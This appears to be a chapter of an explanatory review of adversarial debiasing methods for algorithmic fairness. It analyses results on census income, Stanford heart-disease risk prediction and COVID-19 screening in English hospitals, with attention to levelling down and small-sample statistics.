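Zhang and colleagues used the census data on which Zemel and colleagues had tested LFR, and again predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They aimed for equalized odds between men and women. Both the predictor and the adversary were simple models close to logistic regression. The table gives results for the 16,281 people in the test set, and its last two rows come from the published counts.

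| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Predicted above $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 to 1.1. The model still predicted a high income for almost twice the share of men as of women. Equalized odds permits this difference because a larger share of men had high incomes.

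Women gained very little from this. The debiased model correctly identified two more women with high incomes and 222 fewer men. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, without helping the other, is known as levelling down. Accuracy also fell more for women (3.5 points) than for men (0.5 points), because the model wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women. In a screening model, the same pattern would mean more missed cases in the better-served group, and more false alarms with almost no extra cases found in the group the method was meant to help.

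Zhang and colleagues report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. That is weak evidence of equality, since only 590 women in the test set had high incomes. A 95% confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from about −3 to +5 points. They report only one training run with the adversary, so the results do not show how much the gaps would vary between runs.

### What the theory guarantees

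Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method reaches the chosen fairness measure. The proof has two stages.

Zhang et al. first show that, by the end of training, the adversary predicts no better with Ŷ than without it. The proof assumes that L_A is convex (bowl-shaped) in the adversary's weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the predictor's. It also assumes that the predictor can give everyone the same output, that the adversary has a best set of weights for that case, and that both networks' weights converge (settle).

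They then show that Ŷ is independent of A if A is categorical, the adversary predicts A from Ŷ as well as possible, and its loss equals H(A). H(A) is the entropy of A, the lowest expected loss possible when knowing only the size of each group (0.693 in the example above). If Ŷ contained any information about A, the best adversary's loss would be below H(A), which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to equalized odds with H(A) replaced by H(A | Y), the lowest expected loss possible when knowing only Y.

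Some of these conditions are easy to meet. A predictor with all its weights at zero gives everyone the same output, and sex or race is usually recorded in categories. But the convexity and concavity conditions do not generally hold for neural networks with hidden layers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks violate their assumptions. They also say that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice.

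Developers cannot easily confirm that the adversary is the best possible guesser either. A high L_A can mean that Ŷ contains no information about A, or that the adversary is too simple or badly trained. If the adversary can learn only linear relationships, the theorem rules out only a linear relationship between Ŷ and A. The proof also applies only to the population that supplied the training data, so it does not guarantee fairness at a hospital with different patients. Nor does it limit how much accuracy is lost, since a predictor that gives everyone the same risk satisfies both fairness measures.

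### LAFTR: a guarantee for later users

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, returned to the arrangement in which one organisation recodes the data and a vendor trains on the result. Their method, LAFTR, has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's, and its loss is

L = w₁·L_class + w₂·L_rebuild + w₃·L_adv

L_class is the error in predicting Y, and L_rebuild is the error in rebuilding X from Z and A. L_adv is the adversary's score, which is high when its predictions are accurate. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder, decoder and classifier to lower L and adjusting the adversary to raise it.

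LAFTR differs from the earlier method mainly in how it scores the adversary. For demographic parity, the score is

L_adv = (share of group 0 guessed correctly) + (share of group 1 guessed correctly) − 1

This score is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect guessing. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the software computes the score separately for patients with and without the outcome, then adds the two.

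The best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the gap in flagging rates between the two groups for any classifier trained on Z. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on Z that flags 60% of one group and 20% of the other. An adversary could copy that classifier, guessing the first group for flagged patients and the second group for everyone else. It would be right for 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, so its score would be 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, which equals the gap in flagging rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this copy. Therefore, if the best possible adversary scores 0.05, no classifier trained on Z can have a gap of more than 5 percentage points.

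The limit depends on the best possible adversary, but developers see only the score of the one they trained, and a weak adversary will make Z look safer than it is. Madras and colleagues therefore train the adversary on Z instead of Ŷ, since Z contains at least as much information about A. They also point out that when the adversary receives only yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, training against a perfect one amounts to adding the fairness gap to the loss as an ordinary penalty.

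Scoring each group separately matters when one group is small. In their example, 5% of people belong to a minority, and Z is a yes-or-no value that is "yes" for 40% of the minority and about 3% of the majority. An adversary trained with ordinary log loss predicts a 40% chance of minority membership when Z is "yes" and 3% when it is "no". Both are below half, so the rounded guess is "majority" for everyone and the measured gap between groups is zero. LAFTR's score for the same Z is 0.37. Log loss reflects some of the difference before rounding, but the minority's errors contribute to it only in proportion to the minority's size.

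### The transfer test on health data

Madras and colleagues tested whether one representation could serve several purposes, using Heritage Health data on more than 60,000 patients. They trained the encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70. The original outcome was whether the patient had a nonzero Charlson index, a score for coexisting illnesses that estimates the risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained classifiers on Z, with no fairness constraint, to predict insurance claims for each of ten groups of conditions. The share of patients with a claim ranged from 9% to 60% across the groups.

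Because the encoder had to support tasks unknown at training time, they set the weight on reconstructing X to 1. Otherwise, they explain, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original outcome. Dropping the classification loss worked better in practice.

The gap in the next table is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, averaged over the ten tasks from the published results. The probe for age is a neural network.

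| Source of the predictions | Average gap | Tasks with the smallest gap | Probe accuracy for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.261 | 0 | – |
| Representation, no fairness constraint | 0.244 | 1 | 0.787 |
| Representation, fairness penalty on predictions | 0.232 | 1 | 0.784 |
| Representation, adversary on Ŷ and Y | 0.249 | 1 | 0.786–0.787 |
| LAFTR, adversary on Z | 0.158 | 7 | 0.761 |

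LAFTR's average gap is about 40% smaller than the gap for classifiers trained on the original data, although the paper's text gives the average improvement as about 20%. Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR was only marginally less accurate than the other methods. The adversary that received Ŷ and Y, a design similar to Zhang and colleagues', gave almost no benefit on the new tasks. These results are good evidence that an organisation planning to share Z should train its adversary on Z itself.

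LAFTR did not hide age completely. Guessing the younger group for everyone would give an accuracy of about 0.74, so the probe's advantage over guessing fell from about 5 percentage points to 2. Some leakage is expected because these results come from the equalized-odds version, which allows Z to contain information about age that the Charlson outcome also contains.

The guarantee does not cover these results either, because the equalized-odds version limits the gap among patients with the same Charlson outcome, and patients with the same outcome on a new task are a different set. Only the demographic parity guarantee carries over to every later task, because it does not depend on the outcome.

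### Unstable training and advice in toolkits

Adversarial training may not converge, because each network changes the problem that the other has to solve, whereas ordinary training minimizes one fixed loss. Edwards and Storkey found that a very strong adversary gives the encoder only weak gradients, while a very weak adversary gives uninformative ones. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeded about 90% and pausing the other networks when that accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped.

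Zhang and colleagues call their method "often touchy" and say it diverges quickly with poor settings. In the income experiment, it often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until they raised α during training. They set α to √t, where t is the number of steps so far, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The adversary's influence relative to L_P then grows, but the steps it causes still shrink towards zero.

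A simpler penalty can sometimes match an adversary. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked on a Google system that detects violations of a product policy. The false positive rate for one group of users was 1.44 times the rate for everyone else. An adversary on the last hidden layer reduced this ratio to 1.04 and also lowered the group's false positive rate, but training was unstable. Penalising the correlation between predictions and group membership reduced the ratio to 1.05. Training was more stable, and this method didn't need a second network.

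A much larger comparison, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It covers 45,079 experiments on income, credit, criminal justice, face and text data, none of it clinical. When the adversary was applied to the predictions, changing its weight did not reliably change fairness, and the results were scattered. LAFTR was the most stable method during training. HSIC, a penalty on statistical dependence between the predictions and A, gave the best overall balance of fairness and performance, although it did less well on images. Han and colleagues trained the adversarial methods with gradient reversal, so their results do not show whether Zhang and colleagues' projection would have helped.

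Representations can still contain information about the protected attribute even if adversarial training was stable. Elazar and Goldberg recovered demographic attributes from text representations after adversarial training in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Developers therefore need to train a new probe on the finished encoder's output to check whether the attribute is still recoverable.

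Current toolkits leave much of the tuning to the user. AIF360 fixes the adversary's weight at 0.1 by default, and users must set it to "None" to get the √t schedule. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide recommends a low and possibly decreasing learning rate, frequent checks on validation data and, for some tabular datasets, a network with a single hidden layer. It also warns of mode collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same prediction. Fairness measures do not reveal this, so users also need to check accuracy and the share of positive predictions.

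The guide's example uses the same census data and aims for demographic parity. With a basic configuration, the model predicted a high income for 2% of women and 52% of men, a gap almost three times that of Zhang and colleagues' model without an adversary. After tuning, it predicted a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men. The gap fell from 49 points to 13 and reversed direction, but remained well above the 3 points that the example's code sets as a condition for stopping early.

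## Heart-disease risk from Stanford health records

Zhang and colleagues tested their adversary on census records. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018), Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues applied the same idea to patient records from Stanford's hospitals. They predicted atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), which includes heart attacks and strokes, and aimed for equalized odds across race, sex and age. As far as they knew, nobody had tested before whether a model built from detailed health records could meet that criterion.

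### Statins and the 7.5% threshold

US doctors use estimates of ASCVD risk to decide whether to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. At the time of the study, guidelines advised considering a statin when a patient's ten-year risk reached 7.5%. Foryciarz (2022) describes this threshold as closer to expert consensus than to the result of an optimisation.

The estimates came from the Pooled Cohort Equations, which use nine clinical measurements. Researchers had developed them from five US cohorts of Black and White patients, most of them White. Later studies found that the equations overestimated risk for women and for Chinese patients, and underestimated it for Korean women. Such errors can expose some patients to a treatment's side effects for little benefit and leave others without treatment that could prevent a heart attack.

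The 2026 US guideline has since changed both the equations and the threshold. It replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with the newer PREVENT-ASCVD equations, as Khan and Eaton explain in a guide for clinicians. The new estimates are about 40–50% lower, and the risk bands now start at 3%, 5% and 10%, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). Nearly 25 million more US adults are eligible for statins than under the previous guideline, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase is among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a high 30-year risk.

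### The cohort and the training

Pfohl and colleagues released a draft in 2018 and a final version in 2019, with different cohorts and results. The draft covers 253,547 patients, of whom 5,886 had an ASCVD event. The final version covers 250,509 patients and 3,388 events.

The draft's cohort was patients aged 40 or over with at least two years of records. For each patient, the team picked a random date with at least a year of history before it and a year of follow-up after it. They excluded people who already had cardiovascular disease or had recently taken cholesterol-lowering drugs. The label Y was 1 if a diagnosis code for an ASCVD event appeared at any time after the chosen date.

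Follow-up averaged 3.4 years, so the model did not estimate ten-year risk. If events occur at a steady rate, a 7.5% risk over 3.4 years corresponds to about 20% over ten years. The team still applied the 7.5% threshold, so the model flagged patients at much higher risk than the guideline intended. Partly for this reason, even the ordinary model missed at least 60% of later events in every racial group.

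The patient data X had 71,554 yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient's record contained a given diagnosis, prescription or laboratory test. The features did not include test results, so X could show that a doctor had ordered a cholesterol test but not the patient's cholesterol level. X always included race, sex and age, even when the team trained the model to equalise error rates across groups defined by them.

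The adversary predicted the patient's group from the predictor's score and the true outcome Y. The team trained a separate model for each attribute, plus one without an adversary for comparison. In the draft, they fixed the network sizes and learning rate in advance, weighted the adversary's loss and the prediction loss equally, and chose when to stop training by the AUROC on validation data. This stopping rule ignores gaps between groups, so a different weight or stopping point might have given a better balance between AUROC and those gaps.

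### Results from the two versions

In the table, relative variation is the standard deviation of an error rate across the racial groups, divided by the mean error rate. The precision-recall area is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over thresholds. A model that guesses at random has an area about equal to the outcome's prevalence.

| | Draft: ordinary | Draft: with adversary | Final: ordinary | Final: with adversary |
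|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, adversary for race | 0.793 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| AUROC, adversary for sex | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.743 |
| AUROC, adversary for age | 0.793 | 0.743 | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| Relative variation across races, false negative rate | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.267 | 0.044 |
| Relative variation across races, false positive rate | 0.538 | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.563 |
| AUROC, Black patients | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.740 |
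| Precision-recall area, Black patients | 0.162 | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.158 |

AUROC fell for every attribute in both versions, and fell most for age. Much of the loss for age is in ranking patients of different ages against each other. In the draft, AUROC across all patients fell by 0.050, while the changes within the four age groups ranged from −0.028 to +0.014. An ordinary model ranks a 78-year-old who later has a stroke above a healthy 45-year-old partly because of age, and adversarial training penalises that use of age.

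With the final version, false negative rates became almost equal across racial groups but false positive rates became more unequal, so it met only half of the equalized-odds criterion for race. The paper's text, however, reports that variation in both rates fell.

With the adversary, the model ranked Black patients by risk slightly better in the draft but clearly worse in the final version, while some other groups gained. Neither result is reliable, because the test sets contained so few events among Black patients. The draft's false negative rates for this group, 0.621 and 0.690, match 18 and 20 missed events out of 29. If the final version had the same share of Black patients and the same 10% test set, it had only about 15 events in this group, and AUROC could easily change by several hundredths by chance.

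Pfohl and colleagues attribute the weak results for race mainly to the 39,964 patients whose race was unknown. Only 0.86% of them had an event, compared with 2.0–3.0% in the other racial groups. The adversary could identify this group most easily by its low scores, so training mainly moved those scores towards everyone else's and disrupted the fairly good alignment among the other five groups. Race may be missing partly because these patients had less contact with the hospital. If so, some of their low event rate would reflect missing diagnoses, and training would be correcting for gaps in the records.

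The draft also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. It rose from 0.0205 to 0.0211 with the adversary for age, which Pfohl and colleagues considered a minor change. With so few events, predicting the average risk for everyone would score about 0.0227, so the adversary removed roughly a quarter of the model's advantage over that prediction.

### Who would be offered a statin

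The error rates show more clearly what would change for patients. The next table gives numbers per 1,000 patients of each age, calculated from the draft's published rates at the 7.5% threshold and assuming that events were as common in the test set as in the whole cohort.

| Age | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, with adversary | Later events among those flagged, ordinary | Later events among those flagged, with adversary |
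|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–55 | 7 | 58 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 55–65 | 44 | 66 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 65–75 | 125 | 97 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| 75 and over | 278 | 102 | 43.5 | 26.3 |

With the adversary, the model flagged 176 fewer people per 1,000 among the oldest patients and missed 17 more events. Among the youngest, it flagged 51 more and found about one more event. The adversary therefore shifted statins from older people, about 10% of whom went on to have an event, to younger people, about 2.5% of whom did. This was the study's best result by its own measure, the relative variation in error rates across ages, which fell from 0.382 to 0.129 for false negatives and from 1.05 to 0.205 for false positives.

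The adversary for race had a similar effect. The draft's ordinary model flagged 87 of every 1,000 Black patients and 45 of every 1,000 Asian patients. With the adversary, the model flagged 52 of every 1,000 Black patients and 98 of every 1,000 Asian patients, even though events were more common among Black patients (3.0%) than Asian patients (2.3%). AUROC and the precision-recall area both improved slightly for Black patients with the adversary, yet fewer of them would have been offered a statin. Both measure how well a model ranks patients, but treatment depends on whether a patient's score is above or below 7.5%.

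Pfohl and colleagues warn that equalising error rates, as their method does, can withhold useful risk estimates from groups the model works well for. Training on all groups together might help the groups it works poorly for, but they found that any such benefit was smaller than the loss for most groups. They did not examine combined groups such as non-White women, or whether the method would improve patients' long-term health.

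### Why matched scores can give unequal error rates

The adversary was meant to make the whole distribution of scores the same in every group among patients with the same outcome. If the distributions matched exactly, error rates would be equal across groups at every threshold, and a hospital could move from 7.5% to one of the 2026 thresholds without retraining the model. In practice, training matches the distributions only approximately, and small differences near the threshold can have large effects on error rates.

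Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 patients who will not have an event. In both, 40 patients score well above 7.5%. Another 30 score 7.4% in the first group and 7.6% in the second, and all other scores are identical. At a 7.5% threshold, the false positive rate is 4% in the first group and 7% in the second.

The earth mover's distance, which Pfohl and colleagues used to compare distributions, is the average amount scores would have to move to make the two groups match. Here it is 30 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00006. For patients without an event, adversarial training reduced the draft's average distance between racial groups from 0.0075 to 0.0062, which is still about 100 times larger. For patients with an event, the distance rose slightly, from 0.0226 to 0.0237.

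Giving the adversary the scores as logits, log(Ŷ / (1 − Ŷ)), may have made this worse, because the logit scale stretches out differences between very low risks. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as the step from 7% to 13%. The adversary can therefore push the predictor to remove differences between patients whose risk is far too low to treat, while gaps around 7.5% remain.

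### The same losses without an adversary

Unstable adversarial training could have caused the Stanford results. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) provide a way to check this in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, because none of their methods uses an adversary. They added a fixed penalty to the prediction loss and tested it on 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute.

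| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care in Boston) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive-care stay over 3 days, over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

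The team tested six penalties, each at ten weights from 0.001 to 10. Three compared the groups' average predictions, and three compared whole distributions of predictions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which Louizos and colleagues had applied to representations. Each set had one penalty for demographic parity, one for equalized odds and one for equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

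The penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted, but for readmission at Stanford, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty for sex increased the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. As the weight on equalized odds or equal opportunity increased, performance fell steadily in every group, with few exceptions. This levelling down occurred without an adversary, so unstable training is not needed to explain it.

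Calibration within groups also worsened as these two penalties grew stronger. The ordinary models were fairly well calibrated in each group, despite large differences in AUROC. For readmission at Stanford, AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.80 for patients recorded as "other".

Demographic-parity penalties had more varied effects. Some barely changed performance, and one raised the AUROC for Black patients in the readmission task from 0.66 to 0.69 and their average precision from 0.15 to 0.17. This exception to the general pattern rests on a test set with only about 45 readmissions among Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues also note that a penalty may make the performance loss from fairness look larger than it would with methods that impose the criterion as a strict constraint.

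They recommend against treating a fairness criterion as a goal in itself. They say developers should involve patient groups and others affected by the model, find out how unequal care has shaped the data, and judge the model by the effects of the treatment it triggers. They add that this process may lead a hospital to decide not to use a model.

One alternative is to raise performance for the worst-served group without requiring equality between groups. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used health records to test training methods designed to do this. They concluded that improving on standard training may require more data from the groups concerned, or less noisy data.

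### What the threshold implies about benefit and harm

The study closest to a replication of the heart-disease work comes from the same group. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) predicted ASCVD from insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75. This time they estimated risk over the full ten years, weighting the data to correct for patients who left it early. They again used a maximum mean discrepancy penalty to pursue equalized odds.

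They judged the models by net benefit, which counts correct and unnecessary treatments on one scale. If doctors treat everyone above a risk of t, they are implying that treatment just breaks even for a patient whose risk is exactly t. In its simplest form, net benefit is

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At t = 7.5%, finding one patient who would have an event is worth about 12 unnecessary prescriptions. By this formula, using the table of age groups above, the oldest patients' net benefit falls from 24.5 per 1,000 with the ordinary model to 20.2 with the adversary. The youngest patients' falls from −0.1 to −2.9, and it also falls slightly in the two middle groups. At a break-even risk of about 2.6%, which better suits the draft's shorter follow-up, the adversary would slightly raise net benefit for patients aged 55 to 65 but still lower it for the other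 three groups.

Pfohl and colleagues found a similar pattern in the claims data, where AUROC fell in every racial and ethnic group as the penalty grew. Weak penalties did little harm and improved calibration, because the unpenalized model had somewhat overestimated risk. Strong penalties pulled everyone's prediction towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit then fell clearly in every group, both at the 7.5% risk threshold and at the 20% threshold for high-intensity statins.

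Most of this loss came from miscalibration. When a predicted risk of 7.5% doesn't match the actual chance of an event, doctors who follow the guideline are in effect treating at some other threshold, possibly a different one for each group. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for this could recover most of the lost benefit. But error rates then varied between groups at least as much as they had without the penalty, so a hospital that makes this correction loses the equality it trained the model to achieve.

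After adjusting thresholds for miscalibration, Pfohl and colleagues found that no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients together. They tested separate models for each group and methods that aim to help the worst-served group, among others. They therefore recommend a model that predicts well and is calibrated in every group, with a threshold based on the benefits and harms of treatment. Their argument assumes that the recorded outcome is equally accurate in every group and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. If doctors miss more heart attacks in one group, a model can look calibrated for that group and still underestimate its risk.

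Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain why unequal error rates are often not a sign of a bad model. They consider six ways in which groups can differ, such as in their risk factors, how common the disease is, or how it shows up in the data. The best possible model automatically has equal error rates in only one of the six cases, where the disease is more common in one group but produces the same pattern of features in both, and the model doesn't receive group membership as an input. Adding group membership would then improve the model's predictions and make the error rates unequal. The Stanford models received race, sex and age, so even in this case their best predictions would not have met equalized odds.

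## COVID-19 screening in four English hospital groups

The Stanford models estimated risk over several years. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used a similar adversary for a more urgent task, training a model that screens patients for COVID-19 when they arrive at an emergency department. They reported that error rates became more equal across ethnic groups while performance barely changed.

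They also wrote that nobody had published research on adversarial debiasing in a clinical setting, or on attributes with more than two groups. Both claims are wrong because Pfohl and colleagues had already used an adversary to equalise heart-disease predictions across six racial groups. A 2026 review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, describes that work.

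### The screening task

The hospitals kept patients who might have COVID-19 apart from the rest. If the model missed a case, an infectious patient could end up among uninfected ones. A false alarm would send an uninfected patient to the area for suspected cases.

The patient data X consisted of 26 routine measurements: six vital signs and 20 blood results, such as white cell counts and creatinine. Ethnicity was not an input, although measurements like these can partly reveal it.

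The team trained the model on 701 Oxford patients who tested positive in the first wave of the pandemic, and matched each by age with 20 patients who had attended before the pandemic and so could not have had the disease. They set the threshold to find 90% of cases, then tested the model on 72,223 admissions, including 4,600 cases, at four NHS trusts (organisations that each run one or more hospitals). The test data covered later patients from Oxford and patients from Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire.

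### The adversary and the modified loss

The adversary received the prediction Ŷ and the true outcome Y, as Zhang and colleagues' design requires for equalized odds. It assigned each patient to one of seven categories: White, South Asian, Black, Chinese, mixed, other and not stated. The predictor's loss was

L = L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A

L_P is the prediction loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and α is an adjustable weight. Without the middle term, which is a projection, this is ordinary adversarial training. Yang and colleagues added the term to push the predictor in the right direction early in training.

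With the extra term, the predictor's loss falls at a rate of α + L_P/L_A² as L_A rises, instead of α. The added amount shrinks as the predictions improve. An adversary that uses only the size of each ethnic group has a loss of about 0.7 here, and at that L_A the added amount is 1.2 when L_P is 0.6 but only 0.2 when L_P has fallen to 0.1.

Yang and colleagues assume that L_A starts small, but an untrained adversary that guesses evenly among seven categories has a loss of about 1.9, and the term then adds less than 0.2. Unless the adversary has already had some training, the term is weak at the start, when it is supposed to help. The paper compares the full method only with a network that has no adversary, so it does not show whether the modified loss works better than the ordinary one.

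### Results by trust

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the standard deviations of the true positive rate and the false positive rate across ethnic categories. A model satisfies equalized odds when both are zero.

| Trust | Patients | COVID-19 cases | True positive spread, without → with adversary | False positive spread, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 2,012 | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 |
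| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 2,005 | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 439 | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 144 | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |

AUROC ranged from 0.857 to 0.894 and changed by at most 0.01 at any trust. The true positive spread fell clearly only in Oxford, where the training patients came from. In the other three trusts it fell by 0.001. In Bedfordshire, the two models' overall true positive rates were 84.7% and 85.4%, a difference of one patient out of 144.

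Yang and colleagues give confidence intervals for AUROC and for the overall error rates, but not for the spreads. They report that adversarial training changed the predicted probabilities significantly (p < 0.0001), which shows that the two models gave different outputs but not that one was fairer.

### Measuring fairness with a handful of cases

A true positive rate depends only on the patients who have the disease, and some ethnic groups had very few such patients. The Oxford test set included 51 Chinese patients and Birmingham's included 41. If COVID-19 was equally common in every ethnic group, about four or five of the Chinese patients in Oxford had it, and about two of those in Birmingham.

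With numbers like these, one patient can change the result. Suppose a model finds 86% of cases in each of six groups, and the seventh group has five cases. The spread is 0.021 if the model finds four of the five and 0.049 if it finds all five. That difference is larger than the improvement in Oxford.

Small groups also make the spread too large on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that

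expected observed variance = true variance + average of p(1 − p)/n

Here p is a group's true rate and n is the number of patients used to measure it. The second term comes from chance alone and is large when n is small, so the observed rates will differ even if a model treats every group identically.

If we again assume equal prevalence, the formula gives an expected spread of about 0.08 in Oxford, 0.12 in Portsmouth and Birmingham, and 0.17 in Bedfordshire for a model that truly found 86% of COVID-19 cases in every ethnic group. (The Bedfordshire figure leaves out two categories with ten or fewer patients each.) Every published true positive spread is below these values, with or without the adversary. If COVID-19 had been twice as common in the small groups, the expected spread in Oxford would still be about 0.06. The data therefore give no good evidence that the ordinary model missed more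 cases in some ethnic groups than in others, so they cannot show that the adversary corrected such a difference. They also cannot rule out large real differences.

The false positive rates are more reliable because most patients did not have COVID-19. In Birmingham, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.03. Some of the original spread of 0.051 was probably a real difference, and the adversary may have removed part of it. This is the best evidence in the study that the method helped, but it depends heavily on about 39 uninfected Chinese patients.

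Reporting an interval might not have solved the problem. Intervals are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeats the measurement on many random resamples of the same patients. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a model that was equally accurate for every group. The usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variation in accuracy between groups never included the true value of zero, because resampling adds chance variation to that already in the sample. Subtracting both sources of chance variation fixed this. On real income data, the same correction removed the apparent evidence that true positive rates differed by race and age. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples.

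### The "not stated" category

The records did not state ethnicity for 18% of patients in the Oxford test set, 22% in Portsmouth's and less than 1% in Bedfordshire's. Yang and colleagues kept unstated ethnicity as a category, along with "mixed" and "other", because the three categories included many of the COVID-19 cases. They acknowledge that these vague labels may have made the adversary less effective.

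People whose ethnicity is not stated can belong to any ethnic group, so equal error rates for this category do not measure equality between actual groups. The category may also have dominated training. White and "not stated" patients made up 87% of the 701 training cases, compared with 22 South Asian and 25 Black patients. The adversary could gain most by distinguishing the two large categories, and the predictor would then learn mainly to prevent this. Pfohl and colleagues had a similar problem with patients of unknown race at Stanford. Scoring each group separately, as LAFTR does, would have given the small groups more influence.

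### What the adversary could not see

An adversary that receives only the prediction Ŷ and the true label Y can leave the protected attribute predictable from the network's hidden layers, as happened with age in Madras and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues did not report testing whether ethnicity could be predicted from their network's hidden layers, so it may still be encoded there. This would matter if developers adapted the trained network to new hospitals or tasks, which Yang and colleagues suggest as future work.

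### Hospital as the attribute

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tried to equalize error rates across the four trusts. Hospitals use different equipment and record data differently, and a plot of the COVID-19 cases showed a separate cluster of only Oxford patients. The team pooled all the data, trained on 80% and tested on the remaining 37,577 patients.

AUROC was 0.905 without the adversary and 0.902 with it. The true positive spread fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173 and the false positive spread from 0.0529 to 0.0480. These changes are small and again lack confidence intervals, and the test set included only 247 patients from Bedfordshire.

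The pooled data also contained an artificial link between hospital and disease. All the pre-pandemic patients came from Oxford, so only 2% of Oxford patients had COVID-19, compared with 12% in Bedfordshire. Equalized odds allows this link, whereas demographic parity would have required the model to predict COVID-19 equally often at both trusts.

The training and test patients came from the same four trusts, so the experiment does not show whether the model would work better at a new hospital. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They trained on records from three hospital systems to predict death, readmission and sudden deterioration, then tested on a fourth. Their adversary received the representation Z, and they added a penalty that applies when the best predictor from Z differs between hospitals.

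A linear probe's accuracy for identifying the hospital fell from 72.1% to 39.7%. AUROC at the fourth hospital rose from 0.819 to 0.842 with the full method and to 0.834 with the adversary alone, and it did not fall at the training hospitals. This is more encouraging than the English results, since removing hospital information improved predictions at the held-out hospital, as intended. But Zhang and Li do not name the hospitals or give confidence intervals, and they tested only one held-out hospital. A non-linear probe might also have detected more hospital information.

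### Reinforcement learning as an alternative

Later in 2023, the Oxford group tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the same task (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*). The model receives a reward for each correct classification, and the reward is larger for patients from rarer ethnic groups. The penalty for misclassifying a patient is larger if the patient has COVID-19. Mistakes about small ethnic groups also carry a larger penalty, but the method does not hide ethnicity.

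This time the team trained on Oxford patients from both waves and dropped the "not stated", "mixed" and "other" categories. They also trained the adversarial model again, which provides a partial check on the first paper.

| | Ordinary network | Adversary | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, true positive spread | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Portsmouth, false positive spread | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
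| Portsmouth, overall false positive rate | 36.9% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Birmingham, true positive spread | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.057 |
| Birmingham, false positive spread | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Birmingham, overall false positive rate | 33.3% | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| Bedfordshire, true positive spread | 0.059 | <0.001 | 0.030 |
| Bedfordshire, false positive spread | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
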